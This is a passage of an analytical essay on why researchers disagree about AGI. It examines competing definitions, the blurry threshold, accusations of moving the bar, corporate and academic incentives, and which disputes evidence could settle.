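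Researchers could likewise accept every result from late 2026 and still disagree about whether to call a system generally intelligent. Someone who cares about skill can point to GPT-6 Astra's mathematics, and someone who cares about learning can point to its play in ARC-AGI-3. Someone who cares about labour can point to the freelance projects that Claude Fable 5.2 completed. None of these results would satisfy a follower of Searle, who wants to know whether the system understands anything.

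People who use the same definition also disagree. Around the start of 2026, the policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires outperforming people at "most economically valuable work". Ajeya Cotra rejected this in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. The evidence favours Cotra, because Opus 4.5 completed only 4% of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects. Ball could object that these projects are an unrepresentative sample of such work, but then the two would be disagreeing about evidence, not about what AGI means.

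### A concept without a sharp edge

In June 2026, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared approaching AGI to driving into the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. The question "Are we there?" gets harder to answer as the car gets closer. A driver leaving Los Angeles can say no without knowing exactly where the Bay Area begins, but near its southern edge the answer depends on which towns one counts as part of it.

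In the same way, researchers could ignore their differences over AGI while every system was far from meeting any of the definitions. According to Information Age, Brockman suggested that people looking back in a couple of years would say AGI was created at "about this time", so he seemed to have a gradual arrival in mind. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026) reports that Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, expects AGI to blend into existing growth so smoothly that nobody will find a turning point, even afterwards.

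AI abilities improve unevenly, so machines can be above human level at some tasks and well below it at others for decades. This lengthens the period in which it is unclear whether they count as generally intelligent. Computers beat the world chess champion in 1997 and passed for human in short chats in 2025, but useful home robots may still be years away. If all of a machine's skills improved together, it would pass from clearly below human level to clearly above it fairly quickly.

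People can agree on where to draw a line for a particular purpose even when the border is vague. Many countries let people vote at 18, although judgement matures gradually. The Forecasting Research Institute's thresholds of 90% and five times the cost of labour are arbitrary in the same way. They have odd consequences, because a system that costs six times as much as a worker could become AGI through a price cut, but they let forecasters answer the same question.

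Irving's comparison is also limited because everyone in the car wants to reach the same region and agrees that San Francisco is in it. If one researcher uses "general intelligence" to mean understanding and another uses it to mean the ability to do paid work, a more precise boundary would not help them agree.

### Moving the bar

Defenders of AI often complain that critics change the criteria whenever a machine passes a test. Musser writes that the field used to redraw the boundary between machine and human after each advance, such as programs winning at chess and Go. Forrester similarly accuses the AI industry of having extended the definition of AGI for years.

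Some of this movement is an illusion. Suppose that 100 critics doubt that AGI exists: 30 because machines can't hold a conversation, 30 because they can't remember what they learn, and 40 because they can't do physical work. When a machine learns to converse, the first 30 stop objecting. The remaining critics all cite memory or physical work, so the critics as a group seem to have changed their demands, although no individual has changed their standard. Showing that a critic moved the bar requires evidence that the same person endorsed the earlier standard.

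Even a real change in criteria can be fair. A critic who rejects a test after a machine has passed it should be able to explain how a narrow system could pass, and that explanation should be one that would have been a good objection before anyone knew the result. Critics of the Winograd Schema Challenge meet this condition, because its designers had said from the start that statistics about words should not be enough to pass. Critics who rejected chess as a test also meet it, because Deep Blue could do nothing except play chess.

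Dismissing a success because the machine is "only computing" would be unfair, since that applies to every computer program and no test result could answer the objection. Raising the standard from an average adult's performance to a leading expert's after a system has met it would also be unfair. ARC Prize guarded against complaints of unfairness about ARC-AGI-3 by announcing the test's limits in advance, though ARC-AGI-4's requirement for new ideas may still lead to complaints that the standard has been raised.

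People can also lower the standard for AGI. According to 吴, Huang said in 2024 that AI might reach AGI within five years if AGI meant passing almost any exam designed for people. In March 2026 he accepted a different condition, a company briefly worth $1 billion, and in September he gave none. Anyone who changes the standard should explain why, whether the new one is easier or harder.

### Money and reputation

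吴 observes that each leading company defines AGI in a way that suits its own strategy. OpenAI's charter defines it in terms of economically valuable work, and the company sells agents that do such work. Google DeepMind concentrates on measurement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers the term "powerful AI", which he associates with great abilities and great risks. A company's definition in turn affects what it regards as progress.

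Fortune (2025) quoted the German AI researcher Kristian Kersting as saying that companies had made big investments that "have to pay off". A company can also have a financial interest in denying that AGI has been reached. According to Gizmodo, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, did not expect AGI as defined in the contract with OpenAI "anytime soon", and called self-declared AGI "benchmark hacking". He may well have been correct, but Microsoft also stood to lose rights if OpenAI declared AGI.

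Critics also have professional incentives to reject claims of AGI. The field has been through several "winters", when confidence fell after exaggerated promises, and the AAAI report describes how researchers learned to avoid speculating about the future. Many stopped calling their own work "artificial intelligence". A researcher who wrongly announces AGI therefore risks more embarrassment than one who recognises it a few years late. Goertzel and Bach both lead organisations that pursue other approaches to AI, which would look less necessary if language models were already AGI.

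*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) describes a "goal lottery", in which luck or incentives lead researchers to adopt goals with too little scientific or social merit. One example is the pursuit of top benchmark scores, which bring money and attention even if they are a poor guide to real use. Another is that for decades the field neglected deep learning, the method behind today's models, for reasons that turned out to be mistaken. The paper also suggests spreading computing resources more evenly across research goals, which would presumably benefit many of its academic readers.

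Financial interest is a poor predictor of what individual people believe. Agüera y Arcas works for Google and thinks the language models of 2023 were already AGI, while Google DeepMind researchers rated the same models as only "Emerging". OpenAI's president welcomed the AGI era within weeks of the company's chief executive calling AGI an irrelevant marketing term. Incentives probably explain when and how emphatically people use the term "AGI" better than they explain what people think a model can do.

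### Choices that data cannot make

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would expect disagreement even if everyone in the debate defined their terms, kept to them and had no money at stake, because choosing what to measure involves values. Tests can establish how well a system writes software or comforts a frightened child, but not how much each ability should count towards general intelligence. In a 2024 paper, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues had already traced disputes about AGI to different views of what society should aim for.

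Some researchers compare intelligence with health and well-being, which also involve judgements about what is desirable. A doctor can measure a patient's blood pressure exactly. But if a treatment adds two years of life and causes constant nausea, whether it makes the patient healthier depends partly on what matters to the patient.

Rebecca Johnson objected to OpenAI's charter because letting the market decide which work counts still involves value judgments. If a government doubled the pay of care workers, an AI system could drop below a threshold based on wages without getting worse at anything.

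Even a mathematical definition of intelligence depends on someone's choices. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence as an example of a definition presented as neutral, though somebody had to choose its weights. The word "general" isn't neutral either. The paper lists eight meanings of generality in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a system can do, the variety of data it can handle and its ability to do tasks it wasn't trained on, and a system can be general in one of these ways but not another.

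This argument is convincing about the choice of tasks, but researchers can still settle a good deal with data. People who disagree about the meaning of health still agree that pneumonia is unhealthy. Similarly, a system that is helpless whenever a task changes slightly would fail a test based on nearly any set of values. Once people have chosen a test's purpose, such as predicting which jobs a system could take over, they can check whether the test serves it. The test's designers should state that purpose so that nobody mistakes a forecast about jobs for a judgment about the system's mind.

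### The case that AGI is already here

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in a 2023 essay that AGI had arrived, since language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks also argued in *Nature* in 2026 that AGI is already here.

The argument is strongest on language. Predicting the next word is a single task, like playing chess, but Agüera y Arcas suggests to Musser that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that mastering it gives a system a much broader capacity. People can then ask the system to do an open-ended range of things, and it can use other software where it is weak.

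Some people with brain damage lose the ability to speak or understand words but can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music, so human language and reasoning are at least partly separate. Agüera y Arcas replies that the two are not so cleanly separated in language models. He may be right about the models, but a model that attempts every task and fails at most of them has breadth and a low level of performance.

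Supporters can answer that nobody expects a person to be good at everything either, which is a fair defence against critics who demand perfection. But if supporters claim only that language models are broad and moderately able, many sceptics could agree and object only to calling such models AGI.

### The case that something essential is missing

Other researchers think present systems lack an ability that any general intelligence must have, but they name different ones. Bach thinks it is efficient learning. Goertzel told Musser that Astra works faster than he does but does nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it still lacks a creative spark. Marcus co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, which found in 2025 that GPT-5 could not store lasting memories.

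The AAAI report has a longer list of shortcomings. According to The Decoder, it found that the systems of early 2025 struggled with long-term planning, could not learn continuously and lacked a human-like memory for events. It also found gaps in reasoning about causes and in dealing with the physical world.

The argument is strongest when the missing ability limits everything else. For example, an assistant that learns nothing from its mistakes will repeat them, however much it knows. But a list of missing abilities can go out of date. Models can now work out the rules of unfamiliar games, and notes let them keep some of what they learn, although there is little evidence yet of learning that lasts for months.

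Some of the proposed requirements would also exclude people. Most employees do nothing that Goertzel could not learn to do, and few have made an original discovery. Bach's standard is stricter still, because it requires a machine to learn much better than we do. If people are generally intelligent, learning better than people can't be a necessary condition for general intelligence, though it may be a good description of the system Bach would like to build.

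### The case for dropping the term

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to stop using AGI as the field's main goal. They argue that a familiar word creates an illusion of agreement, and that vague goals lead to experiments whose results can be interpreted as supporting almost anything. They would replace the single goal with many specific ones, chosen with help from other disciplines and from the people the technology affects. In 2026, Yann LeCun and his co-authors also argued that researchers should abandon or replace the term.

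An alternative is to improve the definition, as Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* tried to do. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit they can't rule out that this could work, but they think the words "intelligence" and "generality" raise such high expectations that even a careful definition will encourage hype. They also doubt that a field as varied as AI needs one goal, though they accept that a common goal can be essential for collective action, such as action on climate change.

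Replacing the term "AGI" doesn't necessarily make the goal clearer. Amodei's "powerful AI" matches or surpasses top experts in most important fields, works alone for hours, days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies. This is more specific than "AGI" in some ways, but somebody still has to decide which fields are important and how many count as "most". Cotra's proposal in Planned Obsolescence to state clearer milestones seems more useful, and researchers can follow it whether or not they keep the term.

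### AGI as an artificial scientist

Michael Timothy Bennett, an AI researcher, would reserve the term "generally intelligent" for an artificial scientist. This standard is appealing because it is hard to prepare a model for research when nobody has found the answers it would need to train on. A scientist also has to choose a promising question, plan experiments and give up a favourite theory when the results contradict it.

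On the other hand, most people are not scientists, so the standard is higher than ordinary human intelligence. It may also require less breadth than it seems to. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof would be an extraordinary achievement for any mathematician, but it is little evidence of whether the model behind it could run a chemistry laboratory. No human qualifies if a "scientist" must be able to work in any science, but if one science is enough, the criterion measures depth and a narrow system could meet it.

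### Which disputes evidence could end

Several of these disagreements are about facts. Settling Ball and Cotra's dispute requires knowing whether a system does most paid work, which more testing could establish. Testing could also establish whether an agent with good notes keeps improving for a year. Agüera y Arcas's claim that language opens the way to ever broader ability is testable too. If it is right, language models that improve at language should also improve at tasks that developers did not train them for, including some in kitchens and laboratories. The AAAI respondents' doubts about scaling up current approaches will be harder to resolve, because developers keep changing their methods and somebody will have to decide which ones still count as "current".

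Researchers have to settle disputes about the border by decision rather than evidence. They could agree on a percentage, a comparison group and a price without claiming that anything dramatic happens at that point. They also have to decide how much to value different kinds of work, but people have less reason to compromise on this because the choice may affect research funding and regulation. If Searle is right, better performance could never prove that a program understands anything. Only a change in people's theory of the mind could end the dispute about understanding.

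A prediction from October 2026 shows why it matters to keep these separate. Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report* ended its list of predictions for the next 12 months with "AGI 2027" but gave no definition, so nobody will be able to judge whether it came true. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, contrasts this with the previous year's prediction about AI agents that shop for people, which included figures for sales and advertising. Agents did start buying things, but not enough to reach either figure, so the report marked that prediction as wrong.

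Lee also considers a defence of the omission, that choosing a definition would largely have determined the date. That is true, but Benaich could have given a date for each of several definitions. Readers could then have seen how much of their disagreement with him was about the future of AI and how much was about what the term means.
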